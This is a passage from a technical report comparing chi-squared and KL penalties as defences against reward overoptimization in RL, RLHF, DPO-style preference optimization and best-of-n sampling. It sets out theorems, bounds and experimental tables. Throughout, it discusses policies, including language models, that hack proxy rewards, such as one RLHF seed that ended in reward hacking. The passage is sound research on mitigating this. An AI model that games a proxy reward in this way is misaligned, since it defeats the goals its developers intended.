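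The evidence for using occupancy measures is stronger than the evidence for using χ². In glucose monitoring, penalties on action distributions failed to improve on the reference policy, while the penalties on state-action occupancy gave more than 80 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward. In pandemic mitigation, only the occupancy penalties helped substantially, and even the best of them gave about a fifth of the possible improvement.

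KL did as well as χ² or better in several comparisons. With state occupancy, it did better in both traffic control (−1.34 against −2.18) and pandemic mitigation (−10.24 against −10.68). The traffic result was unstable, with a standard deviation of 22.6 across seeds, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong. KL was also slightly ahead in three of the five comparisons between action-distribution penalties. The clearest win for χ² is in the tomato gridworld, where its occupancy penalties beat training on the true reward, so that baseline is evidently not an upper limit.

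In RLHF, the medians for χ² and KL differ by only 0.13, and the more important difference is in reliability. A language model judge preferred the χ² policies' answers to the reference model's in 52 to 54 percent of comparisons, depending on the seed. For KL, the range was 12 to 54 percent because one seed ended in reward hacking. Across nine coefficients spanning a factor of 100, the χ² penalty improved on the reference policy at five and KL at two. However, this experiment departed from the objective in Theorem 5.1 by penalizing χ² itself instead of its square root, and it needed no discriminator.

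All these results depend on access to the true reward, which was used to choose the best coefficient. That choice matters a lot. In traffic control, with the χ² penalty on state-action occupancy, a quarter of the best coefficient gave −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty. This selection probably didn't favor χ², since outside RLHF Laidlaw and colleagues tried 13 or 14 coefficients for the KL penalties and only seven for the χ² penalties. They also tuned other training settings, mainly to make sure that reward hacking occurred without a penalty.

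The best coefficients do not match the theory well. In three of the four environments with occupancy penalties, the best λ for χ² on state-action pairs was a fifth of σ_U, but the formula gives that value only if r is about 0.98. If the real correlations were lower, these successful policies came from a weaker penalty than the guarantee requires. In glucose monitoring, by contrast, no policy can score higher on the objective than the reference policy at λ = σ_U, so an ideal optimizer would have stayed at the reference policy's −72.6. The trained policies had a median of −113.3. This drop doesn't contradict Theorem 5.1, so the cause is presumably the discriminator or the training itself.

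### Tests by other researchers

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiments in the same five environments and found that the discriminator received too few updates in each round to estimate w accurately. ORPO policies also still visited state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits, where the true χ² is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. When they trained the discriminator for much longer, ORPO visited such pairs far less often and did better in the worst case. In pandemic mitigation and glucose monitoring, the discriminator detected no such pairs under any policy, but Liu and colleagues suspect that it may have missed rare events.

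They also object that in practice nobody can use the true reward to choose a coefficient. Their alternative maximizes the sharper bound directly. It had better worst-case rewards than ORPO, which is unsurprising because it optimizes for them, and competitive true rewards. A more informative test in traffic control and pandemic mitigation sampled 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations. The new method had a higher average and a lower variance than ORPO over most of those correlations. The method still needs a value of r, and Liu and colleagues say that no principled way to choose one exists yet. They chose values between 0.3 and 0.9 by trying several and keeping the one with the best worst-case return.

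A more basic objection is that a penalty strong enough to prevent hacking may also prevent the best legitimate behaviour. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) checked this in four gridworlds. In each, they took three policies: a safe reference, one that hacks the proxy, and one trained on the true reward. They asked whether any λ would make the objective rank the true-reward policy highest. Such a λ has to be small enough for the true-reward policy's proxy gain to outweigh its penalty, and large enough to cancel the hacking policy's advantage.

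Often no suitable λ existed. When the policies chose actions at random but favored those with higher estimated value, a suitable λ existed for all ten seeds in one gridworld and for none in the other three, with both √χ² and KL. When the policies took the action with the highest estimated value 95 percent of the time, a suitable λ existed for 60, 40, 30 and 0 percent of seeds in the four gridworlds with √χ², and for 40, 50, 0 and 0 percent with KL.

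Opryshko and colleagues propose a competing method, and they compared fixed policies without running ORPO. ORPO might have found a fourth policy that improves on the reference without matching the best, which is all that Theorem 5.1 guarantees. Still, their result shows how much depends on the reference policy. One of their gridworlds is a version of the tomato task, on which ORPO had done so well. Laidlaw and colleagues made their reference policy for that task by training on the true reward and then adding 10 percent random actions, so the best behaviour was already close to what the reference policy did most of the time. Opryshko and colleagues trained theirs in a version of the task without the exploit, and a suitable λ existed there for at most three seeds in ten.

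## Chi-squared preference optimization

ORPO needs a second network to estimate the density ratio w. When a language model answers each prompt once, w can be computed directly from the token probabilities, which allows a simpler method. Huang, Zhan and colleagues proposed such a method in 2024, called χ²-preference optimization (χPO). It includes a χ² penalty in the loss function and trains the model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. It changes one line of code in direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method.

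### Preference pairs and DPO

Each training example consists of a prompt, an answer that a person preferred and one that they rejected. The theory assumes that both answers come from the reference policy P and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability s(V(a) − V(b)), where s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). People therefore prefer the better answer 73 percent of the time if its true reward is 1 point higher, and 95 percent of the time if it is 3 points higher.

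RLHF first fits a reward model to these preferences and then runs reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Rafailov and others showed in 2023 that both steps can collapse into one. For the policy that maximizes E_Q[U] − β·KL, as noted earlier, w is proportional to e^(U/β), so

U = β log w + a constant,

where the constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Read in the other direction, this means that any policy is the best policy for some reward, which its density ratios reveal. This is the policy's implicit reward. DPO inserts it into the Bradley–Terry model and adjusts the policy to minimize the average of

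−log s(β log w(a₊) − β log w(a₋)),

where a₊ is the preferred answer and a₋ the rejected one. The unknown constant cancels because both answers belong to the same prompt.

DPO has no separate reward model, but its implicit reward is still a proxy and can be badly wrong on answers that the preference data don't cover. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found consistent overoptimization in DPO and two related methods at model sizes of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

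### Replacing the logarithm

The logarithm in DPO's loss comes from the KL penalty. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) generalized the loss to penalties of the form E_P[f(w)]. Under certain conditions on f, the implicit reward is βf′(w) plus a constant, so f′(w), called the link function, replaces log w in the loss. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the paper explored forward KL (the divergence with the two policies exchanged), the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the α-divergences. DPO's own KL, which this literature calls reverse KL, usually aligned best but made the answers less diverse. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) later compared four α-divergences and got the best win rate from the one closest to DPO's KL. All these alternatives have link functions that level off as w grows, so they penalize very large density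 ratios less than KL does, whereas χPO penalizes them more.

A pure χ² penalty doesn't work here. With f(w) = ½(w − 1)², the best policy gives probability zero to every answer whose reward is below some threshold. A mediocre answer and a terrible one can then both have w = 0, so the reward can no longer be recovered from the density ratio, and the substitution behind DPO fails. Huang, Zhan and colleagues therefore add a KL term:

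f(w) = ½(w − 1)² + w log w, so f′(w) = φ(w) = w + log w.

In this report's convention, the penalty is β(χ²/2 + KL). Because log w falls to minus infinity as w goes to zero, the best policy gives every answer some probability, and the substitution works again. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) show in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that, for any smooth f whose derivative has a limit at zero, a DPO-style loss exists if and only if that limit is minus infinity. Multiplying the KL term by any γ with 0 < γ ≤ 1 leaves the guarantee for χPO unchanged.

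The w in the link function limits how far the policy can go. Suppose all true rewards lie between 0 and R_max. For the best policy under the penalty, βφ(w) then differs by at most R_max between any two answers. Since w averages 1 under P, some answer has w ≤ 1 and therefore φ(w) ≤ 1. The largest ratio must satisfy w + log w ≤ 1 + R_max/β, and because its logarithm is not negative,

w ≤ 1 + R_max/β.

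The same argument with DPO's link function gives only w ≤ exp(R_max/β). At R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, this limit is about 485 million, compared with 21 for chi-squared preference optimization.

### The guarantee

Let X be the error of the trained policy's implicit reward, and let σ² be its variance under P for a given prompt, averaged over prompts. Preferences carry information only about differences in reward, and the mean squared error of those differences, for two answers drawn from P, is 2σ². Standard results on maximum likelihood imply that, with probability at least 1 − δ, σ² is at most a constant times

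V_max² · e^(4R_max) · log(|Π|/δ) / n.

n is the number of pairs, and |Π| is the number of policies that the model can represent, which the theorem assumes is finite. V_max is the largest difference in implicit reward between two answers under any of these policies. The theorem also assumes that the best policy under the penalty is one of these policies.

A small error under P doesn't ensure a small error under the trained policy Q. Huang, Zhan and colleagues bound the error under Q by √(1 + χ²) times the root mean square error under P, which is the uncentred form from earlier. The variance bound σ√χ² does the same job and makes the rest of the argument short. Since Q is the best policy for its own implicit reward U, its penalized score is at least that of any other policy Q*:

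E_Q[U] − β(χ²(Q)/2 + KL(Q)) ≥ E_Q*[U] − β(χ²(Q*)/2 + KL(Q*)).

Replace U by V + X, apply the variance bound to both policies, and use KL ≤ χ². The amount by which Q falls short of Q* in true reward, E_Q*[V] − E_Q[V], is then at most

[σ√χ²(Q) − βχ²(Q)/2] + σ√χ²(Q*) + (3/2)βχ²(Q*).

The bracket contains every term that depends on the trained policy. The possible error grows with the square root of χ²(Q), but the penalty grows with χ²(Q) itself, so the bracket never exceeds σ²/(2β), however far the policy moves. Reinforcement-learning theorists call this pessimism, because the penalty lowers a policy's score more when the data provide less information about it.

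Theorem 3.1 of Huang, Zhan and colleagues has the same three parts. Up to constants, the shortfall is at most

σ√C + βC + σ²/β,

where C = 1 + χ²(Q*) is the coverage coefficient of the policy Q* that serves as the comparator. A large β makes the method too timid to match Q*, which is the second term, and a small β allows overoptimization, which is the third. The best compromise, β = σ/√C, gives a shortfall of about σ√C. To come within ε of the comparator, χPO therefore needs a number of pairs proportional to C·log(|Π|/δ)/ε².

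This guarantee depends on single-policy coverage, which means the reference data have to cover only the policy one hopes to match. If the comparator is P itself, C = 1, so with enough data and a suitable β the trained policy is never much worse than the reference. The guarantees for DPO depend on all-policy coverage, the largest C of any policy the model can represent. This C is enormous for a language model, because the model can represent policies that produce only text the reference almost never produces.

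### Bounded rewards

This theorem is not about heavy tails. True rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and V_max limits the implicit rewards, so the error has a finite moment-generating function and the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives a finite bound for a KL penalty too:

E_Q[X] − β·KL ≤ β log E_P[e^(X/β)].

Preference data make the variance of the error small without making its maximum small. With n = 10,000 pairs, an error of 1 is still possible on answers that make up one ten-thousandth of the reference distribution. The variance is then about 0.0001, and at β = 0.05 the χ² penalty limits the damage to σ²/(2β) = 0.001. The right side of the KL inequality is 0.54, because e^(X/β) is about 485 million on the rare answers. It becomes small only when e^(1/β) is below n, which requires β above about 1/log n. So χ² has an advantage even for bounded errors, as long as the largest ones are rare.

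### The four-action example

Huang, Zhan and colleagues illustrate this with a single prompt and four possible answers:

| Answer | Probability under P | True reward | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a₁ | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| a₂ | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| a₃ | (n − 2)/(2n) | 0 | 0 |

The learner knows that the true reward is one of the two columns, but not which one. For large n, there is about a 13 percent chance that neither a₁ nor a₂ appears in the n pairs of data. Both columns then fit equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. It has no way to identify a₁ from the data, but it should still be able to match a policy that always answers a₀, which has C = 2 and a reward of 0.5.

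Suppose that DPO and χPO both end up with the wrong column. The policies they produce can be calculated exactly. For n = 10,000, their true rewards fall short of 0.5 by these amounts:

| β | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.0004 |
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| 0.2 | 0.038 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

The reference policy's shortfall is 0.25, so DPO does worse than no training in the first two rows. At β = 0.05, DPO gives the worthless answer a₂ 69 percent of the time, while χPO does so 0.05 percent of the time. DPO also makes a₀, the best answer in the data, less likely than it was under P.

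Near β = 0.1, however, DPO does quite well, and better than χPO at the same β. The paper's claim that no β makes DPO work well is based on a harder version of the task, with a second prompt on which a₀ is only slightly better than the other answers (by about 0.04 at n = 10,000). A β above 0.1 is then too large for DPO to learn the small difference, and a β well below 0.1 makes it fail badly on the first prompt. With the two prompts equally common, DPO's smallest shortfall is about 0.013, while χPO's is 0.0025 at β = 0.01. As n grows, DPO's shortfall in this family of tasks shrinks no faster than 1/log n, while χPO's shrinks like 1/√n. Adding an ordinary imitation loss to DPO, a popular remedy, also fails on these tasks. Earlier guarantees for that remedy required the set of possible reward functions to be convex, which isn't true of neural networks.

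### Experiments

Huang, Zhan and colleagues tested χPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. They trained a one-billion-parameter version of Pythia that already wrote summaries on about 93,000 pairs. GPT-4o then compared the trained model's summaries of 512 posts with summaries from the dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the model won, with the standard error over three seeds. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

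| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO | Order of the divergence in χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 | 1.25 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 | 1.25 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 | 1.25 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 1.25 |

At the usual DPO setting (the first row), the difference between DPO and χPO is not significant. With more training or a weaker penalty, DPO deteriorates badly and χPO much less. χPO is therefore more robust to poor settings but does not improve the best achievable result, much like the result of Laidlaw and colleagues for RLHF. Part of this robustness comes from a stronger penalty. At equal β, χPO adds the χ² term to DPO's KL term, and its trained policies had a much lower KL from the reference.

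The last column matters for interpreting the result because only the second row used the link function of Theorem 3.1. The density ratio of a whole answer can be huge, which made training unstable, so in most runs the researchers replaced w with w^(1/4) in the link function. This corresponds to a divergence of order 1.25 instead of χ². For R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, it raises the cap on the density ratio from 21 to about 194,000. According to the paper, similar guarantees hold at lower orders, but with worse dependence on the amount of data. The Hölder bounds suggest why, since order 1.25 requires controlling the error's fifth moment instead of its second. The researchers also tried two weights for the KL term and chose among four combinations, whereas DPO has no such settings to tune.

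Pipano and colleagues ran a larger test. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR, changing only a small set of added weights, and used settings that are standard for DPO. GPT-4 compared the results with the untrained model's summaries:

| Epochs | χPO | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.2 ± 0.8 | 51.8 ± 1.0 | 50.8 ± 0.7 |
| 2 | 48.9 ± 1.1 | 45.0 ± 1.1 | 50.6 ± 1.1 |
| 4 | 48.3 ± 1.1 | 34.7 ± 1.3 | 51.0 ± 0.7 |

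The pattern is the same at eight times the size, but no method improved much on the untrained model, so the test mostly measures how well each method avoids making the model worse. After one epoch, χPO scored slightly below DPO on two general benchmarks: 29.3 against 29.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2 (length-corrected) and 7.900 against 7.925 on MT-Bench.

Pipano and colleagues' own method, SquaredPO, uses f(w) = ½(log w)². They designed it to address a different failure, in which DPO makes even the preferred answers less likely and probability shifts to answers outside the data. Of the preferred answers that lost probability in DPO's first epoch, 99.6 percent kept losing it in each of the next three. In their theory, the cause is the value of w at which f is smallest, which should be at least 1. This value is 0.37 for DPO, 0.57 for χPO and 1 for SquaredPO.

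Averaged under P, SquaredPO's divergence penalizes large density ratios far less than KL does, so it gives no variance-type guarantee. SquaredPO still held up better than χPO over four epochs. Robustness to long training on the same pairs may therefore depend less on the χ² bound than the theory of χPO suggests, and more on how each loss treats the answers in the data.

### Whether KL regularization suffices

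Some later results seem to contradict the claim that KL is too weak. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) proves that a learner with a KL penalty can get within ε of the optimum using a number of samples proportional to 1/ε, rather than the usual 1/ε². (A contextual bandit is a task with a single decision per situation, such as one answer per prompt.) That result needs the reference policy to cover far more than a single good policy. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gets the same rate for KL under single-policy coverage.

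In both results, the optimum is the highest value of the penalized objective, E_Q[V] − β·KL, for a fixed β, whereas Theorem 3.1 bounds the loss in true reward alone. In Zhao and colleagues' result, the single policy that needs coverage is the best policy under the KL penalty rather than an arbitrary comparator, and its density ratios can reach exp(R_max/β).

Their algorithm also subtracts a margin from each answer's estimated reward before applying the KL penalty. The margin grows with the uncertainty about that answer. In the four-action example, it would lower the estimate for a₂, which never appeared in the data. The result therefore shows that KL works well when a separate step adds the pessimism, which is compatible with the claim that a KL penalty alone is too weak.

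Zhao and colleagues have an even stronger result for χ² and other penalties with a strongly convex f, where the 1/ε rate holds without a margin or any condition on coverage. In their simulations, the shortfall under a KL penalty depended on how well the reference policy covered the good actions, but under χ² coverage hardly affected it once the sample was moderately large.

But the sample size depends on coverage again when the goal is true reward. Their result requires a number of samples proportional to 1/(βε). Competing with Q* in true reward requires the penalty on Q*, βχ²(Q*)/2, to be no larger than about ε, so β can be at most about 2ε/χ²(Q*). Substituting this gives a sample size proportional to χ²(Q*)/ε², which is essentially the requirement of Theorem 3.1. With KL, the penalty on Q* is at most β log(1 + χ²(Q*)), so β need not be as small, but the relevant coverage can grow exponentially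 in 1/β.

### Limits

The factor e^(4R_max) in the bound on σ² makes the guarantee very weak unless the reward range is small. If the best answer beats the worst one 95 percent of the time, R_max is about 3 and the factor is about 163,000, more than the number of training pairs in TL;DR. The factor arises because when people almost always prefer one answer, further comparisons give little information about whether its reward is 7 points higher or 9. Huang, Zhan and colleagues call the factor an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model and note that all earlier analyses share it. It is therefore no reason to prefer DPO, but it means nobody can use the theorem to certify a particular model.

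β is also hard to choose because the best value depends on the comparator's coverage, which is unknown. Setting β in proportion to σ removes that dependence, but the shortfall then grows with C instead of √C, which is ten times worse at C = 100. For policies derived from a set of bounded reward functions, the paper proves that some β works for all comparators at once, but it gives no method for finding that value from data.

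The condition on V_max is harder to meet than it looks because it restricts the implicit rewards of every policy in the class on every pair of answers. In training, χPO can only clip the difference in implicit reward between the two answers in each example, to between −2R_max and 2R_max. Pipano and colleagues prove that DPO-style losses, for any suitable f, are the same whether the penalty covers all answers or only those in the data. The loss alone therefore doesn't stop the density ratio from growing on answers not in the data, and the theorem excludes this by assumption.

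Huang, Zhan and colleagues also analyse a version that fits an explicit reward model and then runs reinforcement learning. It replaces the penalty E_Q[w] with E_Q[w/(1 + ηw)], which cannot exceed 1/η, and it doesn't need V_max. This version is more complex than DPO, and the paper doesn't test it.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, object that preference data often don't come from the reference policy. The answers in UltraFeedback, a common dataset, come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, whose token probabilities are not public. The error is then small under the data's distribution, but χPO measures distance from the reference policy, so the penalty no longer cancels the right quantity. Their alternative trains several models on separate parts of the data and favours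 answers to which all of them assign high probability. They prove a single-policy guarantee that doesn't require knowing the data's source, but only for finite sets of prompts and answers. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends χPO to preference labels that are corrupted or have noise added to protect privacy.

The Bradley–Terry model may be wrong. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function explains their choices. A natural goal is then a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee this from single-policy coverage alone. They construct two tasks in which the reference data cover such a policy well (no density ratio exceeds 2) and the learner knows that one of just two preference models is correct. However many pairs the learner sees, on at least one of the tasks some rival beats its policy at least 53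 percent of the time on average. This is because whether a policy can be beaten depends on its rivals, which the data may not cover. An iterative version of χPO, in which the policy plays against earlier copies of itself, has a guarantee if the data cover a nearly best reply to every policy.

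## Best-of-n sampling and chi-squared regularized sampling

The χ² of a trained policy depends on how training went, so a developer has to measure it after training. For best-of-n sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of n reference answers, the distance from the reference depends only on n, so a developer can calculate the limit on the error before drawing any answers.

### Exact divergences

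Let F be the probability that an answer from the reference policy scores lower than a given answer, and suppose for now that no two answers tie. A drawn answer wins if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability F^(n−1). Any of the n draws can be the winner, so the density ratio is

w = nF^(n−1),

a formula that *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) also gives. Under P, F is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the distribution of scores, so averages of w become simple integrals:

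- KL = ∫₀¹ nt^(n−1) log(nt^(n−1)) dt = log n − (n − 1)/n
- E_P[w²] = ∫₀¹ n²t^(2n−2) dt = n²/(2n − 1)

Subtracting 1 from the second gives χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which is about n/2 for large n. The variance bound then limits the rise in average error to σ(n − 1)/√(2n − 1).

| n | KL | χ² | Limit on the rise in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 7.3 | 2.7σ |
| 100 | 3.62 | 49.3 | 7.0σ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 499 | 22.3σ |

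Best-of-n runs separately on each prompt, so σ here is the standard deviation of the error among answers to one prompt.

For the Rényi divergence of any order, Mroueh derives

D_α = log(n^α / (α(n − 1) + 1)) / (α − 1).

At n = 100, the Rényi divergence is 3.9 at order 2, 4.1 at order 3 and 4.6 at infinite order, compared with a KL of 3.6. The orders never differ by more than one nat, because w cannot exceed n. A developer can therefore estimate the χ² of best-of-n from its KL, as about 1.36 times e^KL. A trained policy with the same KL can have a far larger χ². Because w is capped, best-of-n is also never one of the policies in Theorem 1.

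### The largest of n errors

The proxy misleads best-of-n most when the true reward is the same for every answer, so that selection is by error alone. The average error of the chosen answer is then the expected maximum of n independent draws of X, and the variance bound becomes

E[largest of n errors] ≤ μ + σ(n − 1)/√(2n − 1).

Statisticians have known this inequality since 1954, when the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics* published Gumbel's *The Maxima of the Mean Largest Value and of the Range* and Hartley and David's *Universal Bounds for Mean Range and Extreme Observation*. Hartley and David found their bounds with the calculus of variations. In this report's notation, the proof is one application of Cauchy–Schwarz.

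The condition for equality also identifies the distribution that attains the limit. The density ratio has to be a linear function of the error, and since w = nF^(n−1), the error has to be a linear function of F^(n−1). In standard units, with x = (X − μ)/σ, this means

F(x) = ((1 + x(n − 1)/√(2n − 1)) / n)^(1/(n−1)),

for x between −√(2n − 1)/(n − 1) and √(2n − 1). This is a power-function distribution with exponent 1/(n − 1), shifted and stretched. For n = 2 it is the uniform distribution. For n = 100, about 95 percent of the errors lie below the mean, by at most 0.14σ, and the rest range up to 14σ above it. The worst error distribution for a given n is therefore lopsided but has a maximum. It is also different for each n, so no single distribution attains the limit throughout. For any fixed distribution with finite variance, the expected maximum eventually grows more slowly than √n.

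For the Pareto error with index 3, the expected maximum is about 1.354 × n^(1/3), or 13.5 at n = 1,000. The mean is 1.5, so best-of-n raises the average error by about 12.0, compared with a limit of 19.35. No policy with the same χ² could raise the average by more than 13.5, so best-of-n comes close to the worst case here, and most of the gap between 12.0 and 19.35 comes from the variance bound.

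If the error is symmetric about its mean, a smaller limit applies. For large n it is about (σ/2)√n, which is lower than the general limit by a factor of √2. *On cumulative entropies in terms of moments of order statistics* (Balakrishnan, Buono and Longobardi, 2020) gives both limits. The next table compares these limits in standard deviations of the error.

| n | General limit | Limit for symmetric error | Actual rise, Pareto index 3 | Actual rise, Gaussian |
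|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 22.3 | 15.8 | 13.9 | 3.2 |

(The Pareto error is not symmetric, so it can exceed the second limit, and at n = 16 and n = 100 it does.)

### Other ways of choosing among n answers

The 1954 limit applies to any method that returns one of the n answers, because that answer's error is at most the largest error among them. This includes soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n answers at random but favours high scores, and even a selector designed to do as much harm as possible.

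It also limits the χ² of any such method. This follows from replacing the error with the method's density ratio w, which has mean 1 and standard deviation √χ² under P, and mean 1 + χ² under Q. The limit then becomes χ² ≤ √χ² × (n − 1)/√(2n − 1), and dividing by √χ² and squaring gives χ² ≤ (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

Ties can therefore only bring a policy closer to the reference. If a checker scores every answer 0 or 1 and half of the reference answers pass, the χ² of best-of-n never exceeds 1, however large n is. For KL, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula log n − (n − 1)/n is nearly exact when n is much smaller than the number of possible outputs, but the true KL levels off as n grows beyond that range.

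When errors have infinite variance, best-of-n has a stronger guarantee than its χ² suggests. With Pareto error of index 1.5, a policy with a small χ² can have an arbitrarily large average error, but best-of-1,000 cannot, because its density ratio never exceeds 1,000. When best-of-1,000 selects by error alone, its average error is about 268, compared with 3 under the reference policy.

The other concerns rare behaviours. Best-of-n can return an answer with some behaviour only if at least one of the n draws shows it, so a behaviour with rate p under P has a rate of at most np among the returned answers. For a one-in-a-million behaviour and n = 100, this limit is 0.01 percent. A developer who knew only that χ² = 49.3 would have to allow for a rate of up to 0.7 percent.

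### How large n can be

Solving σ(n − 1)/√(2n − 1) for n gives the largest n that keeps the rise in error within a chosen limit:

| Permitted rise in average error | Largest n | KL at that n |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 3 | 0.43 |
| 3σ | 19 | 2.00 |
| 5σ | 51 | 2.95 |

These numbers are small compared with the hundreds or thousands of answers that people who study best-of-n often draw. They are small because the bound assumes nothing about the error except its variance. If the error were known to be Gaussian, n could be more than 400 for a limit of 3σ and about 2 million for 5σ.

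The true reward is guaranteed to improve only if the proxy gain is larger than the bound on the error. Suppose the proxy scores are Gaussian with standard deviation σ_U. Best-of-3 raises the average score by 0.85σ_U and the error by at most 0.89σ, so the true reward is certain to improve if σ is below 0.95σ_U. This threshold falls to 0.62σ_U at n = 19 and 0.45σ_U at n = 51, because the bound on the error grows like √n and the proxy gain only like √(log n). In practice, the true reward may keep improving at much larger n than the guarantee covers.

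*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking as occurring when the true reward is lower past some threshold than at it, while the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising. A developer who knew the threshold could stop there, but it varies between prompts and nobody can identify it from the proxy scores.

### Sampling with a chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues propose a sampler, InferenceTimePessimism, that has no such threshold to find. The name refers to the pessimism that chi-squared preference optimization builds into training. Here the same penalty acts when the model answers a prompt, and the weights stay as they are. In the present convention, the sampler aims to draw from the policy that maximizes

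E_Q[U] − (β/2)χ².

The solution has the thresholded form met earlier, w = (U − λ)₊/β, where the constant λ makes w average 1 under P. To draw an answer from this policy, the sampler goes through these steps:

1. Draw N answers from the reference model and score them.
2. Choose λ so that (U − λ)₊/β averages 1 over those N answers. If the top k answers score above λ, this gives λ = (their average score) − βN/k. After sorting the scores, one pass through the list finds the right k.
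3. Go through a batch of N reference answers and accept each with probability (U − λ)₊/(R_max − λ), where R_max is the highest possible score. Return the first answer accepted.
4. If none of the N is accepted, return one more draw from the reference model. (In the experiments, Huang and colleagues returned the highest-scoring answer instead, and used the same N answers for steps 2 and 3.)

If the reference model's scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and β = 0.02, then λ = 0.8. The sampler accepts an answer scoring 0.9 with probability 1/2, and it accepts about one answer in ten overall. The accepted answers have an average score of 0.933, and the χ² is 5.67. Best-of-13 has nearly the same χ², 5.76, and an average score of 0.929. So for a fixed prompt, the sampler gets only slightly more proxy reward than best-of-n at a similar χ².

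The two differ more in how they respond to changes in N and in the spread of the scores. If N goes from 100 to 1 million, the sampler's target doesn't change, while the average score of best-of-N rises from 0.99 to almost 1. If the scores for another prompt all lie within 0.001 of each other, best-of-13 still moves just as far from the reference, even though the differences in score are probably noise. In the same case, the sampler's χ² falls to about 0.0002, so the answers it accepts are distributed almost as they are under the reference model. The drawback is that the sampler, unlike best-of-n, depends on the scale of the scores.

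The penalty also limits how many draws the sampling needs. The density ratio is capped at 1 + R_max/β, as in χPO, and the average number of draws before an acceptance is no larger than this cap. Huang and colleagues point out that rejection sampling from the KL-regularized policy can take a number of draws exponential in R_max/β. The cap also keeps χ² to at most R_max/β, so at R_max = 1 and β = 0.05 the average error rises by at most 4.5σ for any N, the same limit as for best-of-41.

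### Guarantees as the number of draws grows

Huang and colleagues compare both methods with a good policy Q* whose coverage coefficient is C. The reward model's root mean square error on reference answers is ε = √E_P[X²]. They prove that no method can use this information to guarantee a shortfall in true reward below about ε√C/4, and then examine how close each method comes to that limit.

For best-of-n, up to constants, the shortfall is at most

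R_max · C · log(R_max/ε)/n + ε√n,

provided that n is large enough compared with C. The first term falls with n, because more draws make it likelier that one of them is as good as an answer from Q*. The second is the familiar growth of the error. Since n appears in both, one number has to control both the search for good answers and the exposure to bad scores. The best compromise leaves a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3), where the ideal is proportional to ε. This is not a weakness of the proof. For every n, there is a task with good coverage on which best-of-n falls short by at least about ε^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

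The χ² sampler has a shortfall of at most

ε√C + βC + ε²/β

up to constants, the same three terms as in the guarantee for χPO. N does not appear. It only has to be somewhat larger than R_max/β, and past that point extra draws never spoil the guarantee. With β = ε/√C the shortfall is about ε√C, the best possible.

With R_max = 1, ε = 0.01 and C = 16, and ignoring constants, the best n is about 380, which limits the shortfall to 0.19. The regularized sampler limits it to 0.04 with N of about 400, up to a logarithmic factor. If the developer raises n and N to 10,000, the limit for best-of-n rises to 1, the whole range of the reward, while the sampler's stays at 0.04.

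A single flaw in a reward model can produce this contrast. If one answer in 10,000 is worthless but receives the top score of 1, and the reward model is right about everything else, then ε = 0.01. Best-of-100 returns the worthless answer 1 percent of the time, best-of-1,000 about 10 percent, and best-of-8,192 about 56 percent. At β = 0.05, the chi-squared regularized sampler's target policy has a density ratio of at most 21, so it gives that answer at most 0.21 percent of the time.

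The guarantee is only a lower bound, so a sampler that starts above it can still get worse as N grows. The ideal β is also as hard to know as it was for χPO, so the developer still has to guess a parameter, β instead of n.

Best-of-n does much better if the largest density ratio of Q*, C_∞, is modest, and not just the average one. Setting n to about C_∞ · log(R_max/ε) then gives a shortfall of about ε√C_∞, again up to a logarithmic factor. When C_∞ is close to C, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already nearly optimal, so the χ² penalty can improve on it only slightly.

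### Experiments

Huang and colleagues tested that favourable case. In their main tasks, an answer is either right or wrong. The best policy draws at random from the right answers, so its density ratio is the same on all of them and C_∞ = C.

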